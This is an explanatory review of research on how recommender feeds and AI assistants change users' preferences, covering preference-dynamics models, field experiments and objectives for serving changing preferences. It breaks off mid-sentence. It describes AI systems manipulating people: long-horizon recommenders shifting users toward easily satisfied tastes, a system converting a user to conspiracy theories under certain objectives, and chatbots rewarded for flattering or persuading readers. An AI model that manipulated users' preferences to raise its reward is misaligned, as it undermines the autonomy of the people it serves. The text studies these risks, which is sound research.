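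Many recommendation policies assume that users' tastes are fixed. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses what happens when such a policy is applied to users whose tastes move towards what it recommends. Under some conditions, the policy still learns what the population likes. But a policy that experiments less, and more often recommends what seems to work, can polarize its users. It also varies its recommendations less, and an analyst would need that variation to detect the effect.

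### Liking that feeds on itself

The exposure rule predicts that Alice will warm to sport if she sees enough of it. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, use a rule that predicts the opposite. They assume biased assimilation, in which people move towards content they already like and away from content they dislike. If $p_t$ is the person's preference vector and $q_t$ the item, the update is

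$$\tilde p_{t+1} = p_t + \eta\,(p_t \cdot q_t)\,q_t \qquad\qquad p_{t+1} = \frac{\tilde p_{t+1}}{\lVert \tilde p_{t+1} \rVert}$$

The product $p_t \cdot q_t$ is the person's affinity for the item, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The second equation scales the vector back to length one. Item vectors also have length one, so vectors differ only in direction, and affinity is the cosine of the angle between the person's vector and the item's.

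If the policy keeps showing one item, each showing divides the tangent of that angle by $1+\eta$. (The paper's proposition gives half this rate when $\eta$ is constant, but its proof gives the full rate.) With $\eta$ at 0.1, a viewer whose affinity starts at 0.5 reaches 0.83 after 10 showings and 0.97 after 20. Two viewers who start almost indistinguishable, at 0.02 and −0.02, reach 0.92 and −0.92 after 50 showings.

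Earlier research on this rule, by Jan Hązła and others, assumed that everyone sees the same content, and found that people gather at two opposite poles. If a personalized policy instead picks the item nearest each person's tastes and keeps showing it, those tastes converge on that item. A service that recommended 20 items to a million people this way would leave them with at most 20 different tastes. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse.

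In this model, high ratings are also easy to get. A policy can recommend any item a person likes even slightly, because the person's tastes will shift to fit it. A short trial with two suitably different items is usually enough to find such an item. If the model is right, high ratings are weak evidence that the policy accurately estimated what people wanted when they arrived.

A system could keep a person's tastes where they are by recommending an item that matches them exactly, but the catalogue may not contain one, and repeating the closest item slowly pulls the person's tastes towards it. Dean and Morgenstern propose mixing items whose pulls cancel out. For example, if two items lie on opposite sides of a viewer's tastes, each 30 degrees away, and $\eta$ is 0.1, the first item moves the tastes by 2.3 degrees and the second brings them back to within about 0.1 degrees of where they started.

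This works only if the items are close enough. A random mix draws people towards the direction with the highest average squared affinity, which is the dominant eigenvector of the average of $qq^\top$. For items at 30 degrees, the average squared affinity is 0.75 in the viewer's original direction and 0.25 at right angles to it, so the viewer stays near the start. At 50 degrees, the values are 0.41 and 0.59, and any small deviation grows until the viewer has drifted away.

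The guarantee that tastes settle also requires people to become less responsive over time. If they don't, their tastes keep moving around the target. The policy also requires the starting preferences, but every recommendation used to estimate them changes the person's preferences. Dean and Morgenstern prove that ratings of a varied enough set of items can distinguish the true starting point from others near it, provided the ratings contain no noise and the update rule is known. They leave the noisy case to future work.

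Later models make different assumptions about how people react to content far from their views. In *On personal recommendations in social networks*, Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026) model a recommendation's influence with a bell-shaped curve, so distant content has little effect instead of pushing people away. Sending everyone the same recommendation can lead to either of two stable outcomes in this model. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), people can stop clicking, which ends the recommender's influence on them. Depending on the model, Alice would warm to sport, turn against it, ignore it or stop clicking. Researchers could test these predictions by showing randomly chosen people a few things they dislike, then measuring their tastes again.

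### Learning the dynamics from records

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) train a neural network on records of what people saw and chose, instead of choosing an update rule in advance. Given a person's history, the network outputs a probability distribution over their next preferences. An assumed choice model, a version of the logistic rule, then converts those preferences into a probability for each item in the next list. The network is trained to make these predicted choices fit the real ones. Because the records don't include the preferences themselves, the network's estimates are whatever preferences would explain the choices if the choice model were true.

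To predict the effect of a new policy, the researchers continue a person's history in simulation. At each step, the new policy picks a list, the model draws a choice from it, and both are added to the history. Running the simulation many times gives a range of possible futures. A second network estimates people's initial preferences from their later behaviour, so the researchers can also estimate how someone's preferences would have developed under a different policy from the start.

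Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because nobody knows real people's true preferences to check the estimates against. The data were 10,000 records of ten steps each. The simulated users gradually adopted tastes they expected their feed to satisfy. The network predicted their preferences almost as well as a calculation that used the true model of how those preferences changed.

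### Safe shifts

A forecast of changed tastes doesn't show whether the change is bad. Carroll and colleagues avoid defining bad changes by listing "safe shifts", changes they are fairly willing to trust, and flagging policies that depart from them. One candidate is no change at all. Another is the "natural" shift that people would undergo with a random recommender, as a stand-in for having no recommender. Their measure of distance from a safe shift is

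$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot u_t^{\pi} - x_t \cdot u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the item the person chooses, $u_t^{\pi}$ is their preference vector under the policy, and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is what that vector would have been under the safe shift. Suppose Alice picks a boxing video that has a value of 0.9 under her present tastes but would have had a value of 0.1 under her original ones. The choice adds 0.8 to the distance from her original tastes.

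The study compared a short-sighted policy, which maximizes engagement at the next step, with one that uses reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over a long horizon. A third policy also plans ahead, but it is rewarded during training for choosing items that people would have valued under the safe shifts. The table shows how each policy's chosen items score under three sets of preferences.

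| Preferences used to score the items | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with safe-shift terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's current ones | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's initial ones | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those after a natural shift | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon policy's total is 35% lower than the short-sighted policy's, even though its engagement is 31% higher. The long-horizon policy shifted people to tastes that were easier to satisfy, and they ended up choosing things they would, on balance, have disliked before. The short-sighted policy shifted their tastes in the same direction, but less.

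The 35% figure depends on giving the three scores equal weight. The long-horizon policy would have the higher overall score if each safe-shift score had less than about a third of the weight given to engagement. Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulation to reward manipulation. Users with certain tastes chose less randomly, so a policy could get more engagement by shifting users toward those tastes. The result therefore shows that planning ahead can lead a policy to change users' preferences, but not how much real systems do so.

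The measure can also be negative, unlike an ordinary distance, because it is a difference in how much people value the items. The policy with safe-shift terms scores 6.21 by initial preferences and 5.28 by current ones, so its distance from the initial preferences is −0.93. For the same reason, a large change of taste can leave the distance at zero.

Random recommendations are also a doubtful baseline for natural change, because they can themselves change people a great deal. If the exposure rule is right, a random feed leaves people nearly neutral about everything. If people instead follow biased assimilation with a constant step size, Hązła and colleagues' result implies that a random feed eventually polarizes them.

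Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, extend the idea from recommenders to AI systems in general. They propose a budget for how far a system may move people's preferences from where a baseline policy would have left them, measured through the choices people make in a fixed context. Fixing the context would help to separate changes in preferences from changes in the options available. The budget still depends on which baseline is chosen.

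### If the choice model is wrong

Carroll and colleagues' method can infer preferences from choices only by assuming how the two are linked. Stronger tastes and more careful choosing look the same in the data. If a redesigned app gives people more time to look through the list, their choices will become more consistent. A network that treats care as constant will then wrongly estimate that their tastes have become stronger, and the safe-shift scores calculated from those estimates will contain the same error.

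In the simulations, moderate errors in the assumed level of care made little difference to the estimated preferences, while larger errors made the estimates less accurate. A wrong choice model also predicted choices less well, which an analyst can check without knowing anyone's true preferences. But different beliefs about preferences can predict exactly the same choices, and the check can't detect such errors. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this problem and avoided it in their tests partly by restricting the shape of the network's estimates.

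Even with the right choice model, the learned dynamics can fail when a policy changes people's preferences in ways that are rare in the training data. The researchers trained the long-horizon policy, which changed people most, entirely on behaviour simulated by their network. The network estimated this policy's total score at 7.17, but the true score was 3.36. For the policy with safe-shift terms, the estimate of 15.15 was close to the true 15.52, so the network still ranked the policies correctly. One likely reason for the overestimate is that about half of the network's training data came from a policy that was random most of the time, so the data included few people whom a recommender had pushed hard in one direction.

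An analyst could predict only behaviour, without a choice model, and still forecast clicks under a new policy. But those forecasts would not show whether people click more because their preferences have changed.

### Few fits to real users

The papers by Curmei, by Dean and Morgenstern, and by Carroll each introduced a model using mathematics or simulation. Nobody appears to have published a fit of any of these models to data from real users since. In 2024, Dean and colleagues found that most research in the area uses such models to anticipate or control the effects of recommenders, and little uses them to monitor what happens to real people. Most work from 2025 and 2026 has followed the same pattern.

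The closest thing to a real test comes from Netflix. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, fitted a choice model to about two million American users and 7,000 titles over 35 days. The utility of title $j$ for user $i$ on day $t$ is

$$u_{ijt} = A_{it} \cdot B_j + \text{recommendation bonus} + \varepsilon_{ijt}$$

The vector $B_j$ holds the title's attributes, which the model learns from viewing. $A_{it}$ is the user's preference vector, which the model estimates from everything they have watched so far in the period. The bonus applies when the title appears prominently on the home page. Netflix's system varies some recommendations at random to learn, which lets the researchers separate the bonus from the user's tastes.

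The model was tested against a randomized experiment with eight groups of about a million users each, in which some categories of titles appeared more often and others less. It had to predict where the lost viewing would go, such as which other titles would gain it. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the results.

This is strong evidence that the model describes immediate choices well, but much weaker evidence about changing tastes. The bonus is a context effect that lasts only while the title is on display. The preference vector moves after someone watches a sport film, but the film may have changed the viewer's tastes or only revealed a taste they already had. Zielnicki and colleagues say they are more interested in how preferences evolve than in separating these two explanations.

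Random variation in recommendations could help to separate the effect of past viewing from existing preferences, just as a price cut helps to separate habit from taste. If people who watched a sport film only because Netflix happened to show it went on to watch more sport, the film probably had an effect. The researchers argue that this variation identifies the influence of past viewing, but their experiment tests only what people watch instead when the recommendations change.

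Other recent papers fit models to real data but address different questions. *Stay or Stray* (2026) fits a model of the loop to about 410 million interactions on a music service, mainly to study whether the system favours popular songs. *A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past* (2026) uses a film genre's share of viewers' past choices to estimate how much they want that genre. It leaves preferences that evolve over time to future work.

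Ordinary company records may not be good enough to show how recommendations change preferences. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) examines six months of logs from a news app, with profiles of 1,583 users. The recommendation logs miss some of what people saw, because readers also found articles in other parts of the app. Each profile stores only the user's current stated interests. If a profile lists football, an analyst can't tell whether the reader added it before or after the app started showing them football news.

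## Do recommendation feeds and AI assistants change preferences in practice?

Company logs rarely show whether a feed has changed what people want, but an experiment can. To test whether a feed full of sport videos would turn Alice into a fan, researchers should assign people to feeds at random, because people who already like sport tend to seek it out. They should measure liking for sport outside the feed, for example by offering everyone the same list of videos on another site. They should measure it again some weeks after the feeds return to normal, because a change that has faded by then was only a passing state.

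Clicks inside the feed fail the second requirement, because the feed also determines what there is to click on. Data from *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) show how much this matters. The researchers built a site resembling YouTube, where people watched a political video and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. A balanced version always offered two videos from each side, while a slanted version offered three from the same side as the video just watched and one from the other.

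Suppose someone starts with a liberal video and then picks at random. On the slanted site, their first choice is liberal with probability 75%. Their second is liberal with probability 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5%, and their third and fourth with probability of about 56% and 53%. The average is 62%, compared with 50% on the balanced site, so the slant adds 12 percentage points. In the experiments, the slant raised the liberal share of liberals' choices by 6 points and lowered the liberal share of conservatives' choices by 12, so it changed participants' choices no more than it would have changed random ones. The participants did have preferences, since every group chose videos from its own side 4 to 5 points more often than chance would predict.

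### Wanting a film or expecting to enjoy it

People may choose differently from the same options because their beliefs have changed. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) tested this on MovieLens, a non-commercial website that recommends films but does not stream them. For each of more than 1,000 users, they took the 750 films the site would most strongly recommend and divided them at random into three groups. The site could recommend films in the first group, and the researchers also asked users how good they expected those films to be. They asked the same question about films in the second group, but the site did not recommend them. The third group served as a control.

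Over six months, users watched 1.2% of the control films, 1.4% of the films they were only asked about and 3.0% of the films the site could recommend. Merely bringing a film to someone's attention therefore had little effect. Recommendations worked partly by giving people information. When users were unsure about a film, a recommendation made them more certain and moved their expectations closer to the site's prediction. It also made them more likely to look up the film's details.

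Someone who watches a film because they have learned that they will probably enjoy it may have the same preferences as before. Aridor and colleagues also found that people learned about similar films from watching one. A user who enjoys one recommended thriller may therefore expect to enjoy others and watch several more. Their viewing record would look much the same if they had acquired a taste for thrillers.

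An experiment on Spotify, *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020), has the same limitation. It measured how many podcasts people streamed, and how varied those podcasts were, when the app's home screen included a shelf of podcasts to try. Both outcomes measure consumption, so they can't separate the effects of people's tastes, their beliefs and what was on the shelf.

Porcaro and Gómez (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, came closer to measuring tastes. For 12 weeks they sent 110 people in southern Europe daily recommendations of electronic music, a genre the participants did not know well or particularly like. The listeners became more open to it, and both their positive and their negative associations with it weakened. But the study had no comparison group without the recommendations, so some of the new openness may have come from answering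 questions about the genre for three months.

### Political views and feed algorithms

Most of the large experiments on feeds are about politics. Liu and colleagues ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total, who watched videos on a site for about 23 minutes on average. They surveyed participants about gun control or the minimum wage a week before they used the site and again immediately afterwards. Slanted recommendations almost never changed people's views. The two exceptions, both in the same experiment, were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the fourth experiment, people could not choose their videos and some had to watch increasingly extreme ones, but this had no substantial effect either.

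The survey could detect changes of opinion. When Liu and colleagues gave people with moderate views either a liberal or a conservative first video, the choice of video affected their opinions by two to three times the smallest effect of recommendations that the experiments could reliably detect. The null result is therefore good evidence that one session of slanted recommendations does little to change views on these two issues. It is much weaker evidence about months of viewing, or about topics on which people have not yet formed an opinion.

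During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw quite different political content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) point out in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that removing an algorithm may have no effect even if introducing it did. They tested both changes at once on X in the summer of 2023, when users could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. They paid 4,965 Americans to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and a survey company then asked the participants about their views. The table shows the effects in standard deviations. In the first five rows, positive numbers mean more conservative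 or more partisan answers.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Rejecting the investigations into Donald Trump | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| All views on policy and current events | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Partisanship and dislike of the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Use of X | 0.14 | −0.06 |

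Switching the algorithm on made people's views slightly more conservative. With a difference of 0.12, a random person who switched it on would be more conservative than a random person who did not about 53% of the time. Switching it off had no significant effect on any outcome in the table. About three times as many people took part in that comparison, so its results are precise enough to rule out an opposite effect of the same size.

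The measure of policy priorities comes closest to measuring a preference, because participants ranked policy areas by importance. But a person who sees more posts about crime may rank it higher because they believe it is rising, without caring any more about safety than before. The other questions whose answers changed were mostly about people and events in the news, and those answers depend even more on beliefs.

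Gauthier and colleagues argue that the effects persist, partly because people who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists. With the accounts they followed by the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in a chronological feed would have been 9 percentage points higher. They would still see those posts if they turned the algorithm off. The lasting change could therefore be in the posts available to them, with their views depending on what they continue to see.

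The trial cannot settle this, because people were still using their assigned feeds when they took the final survey. The evidence for persistence comes from other users, who had already been on the algorithmic feed and did not change when they left it. Those users were slightly younger and less likely to have a degree, and Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured differences could also explain part of the asymmetry.

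Changing the position of particular posts, instead of the whole algorithm, can affect how people feel about the other party. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), a browser extension moved hostile political posts up or down in people's X feeds for ten days. It cut exposure to these posts by 91% in one experiment and raised it by 23% in the other. The 1,256 people who completed the study answered a survey outside the platform the day after it ended.

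That follow-up came only one day later, which is too soon to rule out a passing mood. According to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, the immediate effect of tweets selected by Twitter's algorithm was to make readers feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents than tweets from a chronological feed did. Some of that feeling could easily last until the next day without becoming a settled dislike.

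### Four weeks with a relationship-seeking AI

An AI assistant can respond to what a person says, so it might influence them more than a feed does. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, and assigned people to them at random. The table compares people given relationship-seeking versions with people given relationship-avoiding ones.

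| Measure, from 0 to 100 | Difference |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was, first session | +11 |
| How engaging the AI was, twentieth session | +4 |
| How helpful the AI was, whole month | +0.2 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

As the month went on, people enjoyed the warm versions less and the cold ones more. Yet those who had the warm versions ended the month with stronger intentions to seek AI companionship, after adjusting for their initial intentions (95% interval 3.2 to 8.5 points). The effect was strongest for a moderately warm version. Kirk and colleagues interpret the results as a separation of wanting from liking, which psychologists also find in addiction.

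This experiment is among the best evidence that using an AI can change what people want from AI. The researchers assigned people to versions at random, asked about their intentions before and after, and asked about AI companionship in general, not just the version each person had used. But an intention is not a choice, and it can depend on beliefs as well as preferences. People with the warm versions came to see their AI as more like a friend, so they may have expected more from companionship than before.

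The main weakness is that participants were not surveyed again after the four weeks. Sadness at the end of conversations rose mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access to the AI, and sadder people intended more strongly to seek companionship. Part of the 5.8 points may therefore have been a temporary reaction to the study ending. Asking again a month later would have shown how much of the 5.8 points remained.

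A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation, and a month later the warm versions had no detectable effect on their intentions. These people had talked to the AI less than the main group had, and longer ago, so the result could mean either that it takes repeated conversations to change what people want or that the effect of a conversation fades within a month.

Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. That number is hard to interpret by itself because they sorted people into four groups by whether wanting and liking rose or fell, and noise alone would put about a quarter of people in each. The difference between versions is better evidence. For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed this pattern.

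### Value judgments in 1.5 million conversations

Four-week trials show what an assistant can do under controlled conditions, but not how often it influences people's values in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, during one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI models read and classified the conversations.

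One of their categories, "value judgment distortion potential", covers conversations where users hand moral judgments over to the AI. A user who regularly asks Claude whether they are a good person counts as a moderate case, and one who trusts only its ethical guidance counts as severe. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, about 1 in 2,100 conversations are severe cases, 1 in 210 are moderate and 1 in 70 are mild. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have nearly 48,000 severe cases daily.

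The severe rate is less certain than the large sample suggests. The AI's ratings were within one level of human ratings over 95% of the time, but moderate cases are ten times as common as severe ones. If the AI rated 5% of the moderate conversations as severe, about half of the conversations it rated severe would be mistakes.

Logs like these cannot show lasting changes in anyone's values. Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single conversations, so they did not know what a user valued beforehand or what happened later. They also had no comparison group of similar people who did not ask Claude for advice. Someone who asks whether to leave a partner may already have decided to leave and want support.

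The researchers looked for signs of actual harm, such as users saying they regretted following the AI's advice. They found such signs for actions, including sending messages to partners that users later felt were not really theirs, but none for value judgments. The lack of such signs is weak evidence that values stayed the same, because a person who has fully adopted a new value has no reason to regret it. Similarly, most users who appeared to have acted on a false belief that Claude had endorsed continued to believe it.

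### Two weeks without AI assistants

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for a randomly assigned period of either one day or two weeks. A browser extension blocked the assistants' websites. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

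The trial measured people's social lives and wellbeing, not their preferences, but its design would work well for studying preferences. Its closest measure of preference was how much people used AI afterwards. At the follow-up, the two-week group reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on it than the one-day group. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the difference in use was not significant. People who had just been paid to avoid AI may have underreported their use, or the records may have covered too few people to detect a real difference.

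The researchers could have added a small measure of whether people wanted AI less. Every participant had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week. The researchers could have asked each person, before the trial and again at the follow-up, for the lowest payment they would accept to give up AI, with a real chance of having to do so at that price. The prices people give depend on how researchers ask for them, but both groups would have answered the same question.

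### How much do the null results rule out?

People who suspect that feeds and assistants do change preferences object that the trials with null results were short and that many participants were adults whose views had already settled. This objection has some merit. Participants in the X trial were about 50 years old on average, and nearly all Facebook users had been on an algorithmic feed for years before researchers switched it off. A University of St.Gallen summary of the X trial also suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

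Slow effects are also very hard to detect in a short trial. Suppose a feed moves people's preferences by 0.1 standard deviations a year, at a steady rate. After seven weeks the effect is about 0.013. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size $d$ with a single survey, researchers need about

$$n = \frac{16}{d^2}$$

people in each group. That is nearly 90,000 people per group after seven weeks, compared with 1,600 after a full year. Surveying people beforehand reduces both numbers, but the seven-week trial would still need over 50 times as many people.

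However, the same calculation could be used to dismiss any null result, so it is not evidence that slow effects exist. The reply also depends on small effects adding up, and some clearly do not. In the trial of relationship-seeking AI, the warm versions lost most of their advantage in engagement within 20 sessions. Earlier experiments on repeated exposure also found that liking for something new often rises with exposure and then falls.

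Even in a short trial, researchers can look for effects that build up over time by measuring people often. Zhao and colleagues asked participants every day how many people they had interacted with, and the difference between the two groups widened over two weeks. A slow change in preferences should produce a similar widening gap. If unsettled preferences are easier to change, the gap should also be larger among young people and on unfamiliar topics.

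The results so far loosely fit that second prediction. On X, views on current events changed but partisanship did not, and a month of conversations changed people's intentions about AI companionship, which two thirds of the participants had not tried in the previous year. But these trials differed in many other ways, including how long they lasted and how they measured change. A direct test would follow teenagers and older adults on the same randomly assigned feeds for a year, then offer both groups the same choices some months later. Comparing two feeds with 1,600 people each would take 3,200 people, fewer than completed the X trial, though testing each age group separately would double that number. Keeping participants on their assigned feeds for a year would be harder than recruiting them.

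## Which of a person's changing preferences to serve

Even if an AI assistant knew exactly what a person wanted on every day of their life, and how each of its actions would change that, it would still have to decide which of those preferences to act on. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a woman with health problems who asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget the rule and order fast food. Both requests are clear, and more data about her preferences would not show which one should count. Nor would more data show which choices should count for the people whose choices between kidney patients changed within two weeks.

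The decision is harder because the assistant can influence the woman's preferences. It could soothe her worries about her health until she was content with meals that would once have horrified her.

### A decision model in which the person changes

Engineers often describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action in the current state, and a transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. The reward function never changes, which suits the score in a game but not a person whose preferences change.

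Carroll and colleagues' dynamic reward Markov decision process puts the person into the model. Besides the state of the world $s$ and the system's action $a$, it has a state of mind $\theta$, which changes along with the world:

$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

A person has a reward function, $R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$, for each state of mind $\theta$. Each function assigns a reward to any step, including steps when the person is in a different state of mind. For example, a sober person can object to something they would agree to when drunk. The state of mind includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because methods that learn rewards from people's feedback do not separate them. Even a passing state such as hunger can therefore change $\theta$.

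Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. The designer then has to choose a rule for scoring whole histories. Carroll and colleagues prove that once the designer has chosen a rule, an ordinary Markov decision process can represent the problem, with the full history included in each state. But the proof works for any scoring rule, so it does not help the designer choose one.

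### Converting Bob to conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a believer, and if it does nothing, he goes back to his normal self. With his original preferences, Bob rates each step with conspiracy theories at −100 and each step without them at 10. Once converted, he rates a step with them at 100 and a step without them at −100. The table gives the totals over ten steps, starting with an unconverted Bob.

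| Preferences used to score the steps | Never show them | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original ones throughout | 100 | −1,000 |
| A converted Bob's throughout | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Whichever he has at each step | 100 | 800 |

The best policy in the first row is the worst in the second, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

The last row scores each moment by the preferences Bob has at that moment. Under this rule, converting him is the best policy once the system plans more than two steps ahead, even though the rule may seem like a fair compromise. Conversion scores 110 points less than doing nothing on the first step and 90 points more on each later step. Over two steps, conversion scores 0 and doing nothing scores 20. Over three steps, the scores are 100 and 30.

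Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two sets of preferences and a one-way change between them. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could be without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change, however much reward it loses at first.

Planning less far ahead protects Bob but causes other problems, such as clickbait. Clickbait gets a good rating now but loses the user's trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will always choose it. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid this.

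A defender of moment-by-moment scoring could argue that Bob is better off as a believer if the ratings are right. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes good moments can make up for bad ones, and that a point means the same to Bob before and after his conversion. Bob also couldn't protect himself by exaggerating his ratings. Over ten steps, he would have to rate the first step of conspiracy theories below −800 to make doing nothing the better policy. If he rated it at −801, a converted Bob could reverse the result by rating each later step at 101 instead of 100, and neither would have a reason to stop exaggerating.

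Scoring every step by Bob's initial preferences prevents the conversion, but only if he starts out unconverted. If he is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, its best policy is to keep him one, drawing him back in if he loses interest by chance. Relearning his preferences periodically might not help, because if the system has kept him a believer, he will say he wants to remain one.

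A system that serves a person's initial preferences may still change that person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. With encouragement he would become one, and would then hate it. A system that serves his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would rate every step of his new life −10.

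### Eight objectives and how they fail

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to score a history. The table applies each to an unconverted Bob, with a system that can plan more than two steps ahead, and to Derek before he has written anything.

| Objective | Preferences that score each step | Converts Bob? | Makes Derek a poet? | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that step | Yes | No | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
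| Final reward | The person's at the end | Yes | Yes | Ignores objections the person had earlier |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | No | Yes | Locks in the starting preferences, and can make the person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | No | Yes | Gives up on helping people change for the better |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that step, provided the system does not affect how they develop | No | No | Often allows only doing nothing |
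| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | No | Yes | Limits what the system can do, and still favours clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set chosen as correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set | Someone has to choose the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could have | No | No | Often allows only doing nothing |

The natural shifts objective resembles one of the safe shifts in the earlier research on recommenders. ParetoUD, one of the paper's own proposals, allows a policy only if it does at least as well as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among those policies, the system picks one that it cannot improve under one set of preferences without making it worse under another.

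Unless the designer declares one set of preferences correct, only ParetoUD and the constrained objective leave both Bob and Derek alone, and they do so by having the system do nothing. Under ParetoUD, a single objection rules out a policy. Like ranking options only when a person's choice holds under every way of asking, it is least useful where the person's preferences conflict. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no useful policy qualifies, designers should consider whether to build the system. "Doing nothing" can also be hard to define, for example for a news feed that has to show something.

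Many existing systems come close to optimizing one of these objectives, though no one chose it. A recommender that maximizes clicks over a long period comes close to maximizing real-time reward. Companies train chatbots partly on comparisons that people make after reading each answer, which is similar to maximizing final reward. A chatbot could do well under this training by flattering or persuading the reader. Carroll and colleagues admit that this interpretation is a stretch, since it treats each word as a step that may change the reader's preferences. If each whole reply counts as a step, the same training looks myopic.

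All these examples are toy problems with invented ratings. They prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail with real people.

### The same numbers can describe corruption or growth

Diana is tired and on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired.

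These numbers are the same as Bob's, and the two problems also have the same states, actions and transitions. Any scoring rule that uses only this information must therefore treat Bob and Diana alike. No such rule can tell the system to nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, however accurately their ratings are measured. Not everyone would agree that the system should nudge Diana, since a tired person may have good reason to want to be left in peace.

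A natural objection is that the model leaves out an important difference between Bob and Diana. Conspiracy theories change Bob by giving him false beliefs, whereas Diana need not believe anything false to enjoy exercise. A designer could add beliefs to the model and score each step by what the person would want if their beliefs were correct. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on an incomplete description, but they doubt that designers could include everything relevant in practice, especially for systems that influence people in many different ways.

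### Philosophers on past and future selves

Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem for people who choose on their own behalf. Parfit's *Rationality and Time* (1984) describes the self-interest theory, which holds that people should do whatever is best for themselves and give equal weight to every part of their future. His *Reasons and Persons* discusses the view that what is best for someone is whatever would best fulfil their desires throughout their life. Taken literally, this includes desires they no longer have. Someone who spent their youth wanting to be a poet might then have a reason to write poems in old age, long after losing interest.

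If that seems absurd, it is harder to explain why desires someone doesn't have yet should count. Parfit discusses a rival theory, the present-aim theory, under which people should act on the aims they have now. Carroll and colleagues liken it to their initial reward objective.

Parfit considers past desires that depend on value judgements or ideals separately from other past desires. The reason someone dropped a desire seems relevant to whether it should still count. Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) describes Blandine, who for years wanted to play in a band but has recently committed herself to particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join their band and a university offers her a place. Her old desire gives her little reason to join the band if she now thinks she was wrong about the value of music, but if the desire simply faded, it is less clear why the new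 one should take priority.

Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average of the utilities of a person's past, present and future selves. In a summary of *Choosing for Changing Selves*, he argues that future selves deserve some weight because the decision affects them, and that past selves deserve some if the person owes them gratitude for their sacrifices. These reasons do not determine the exact weights, so people in the same position can reasonably choose differently.

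The weights would decide Bob's case. If his original preferences get weight $w$ and a converted Bob's get $1-w$, the system should do nothing when

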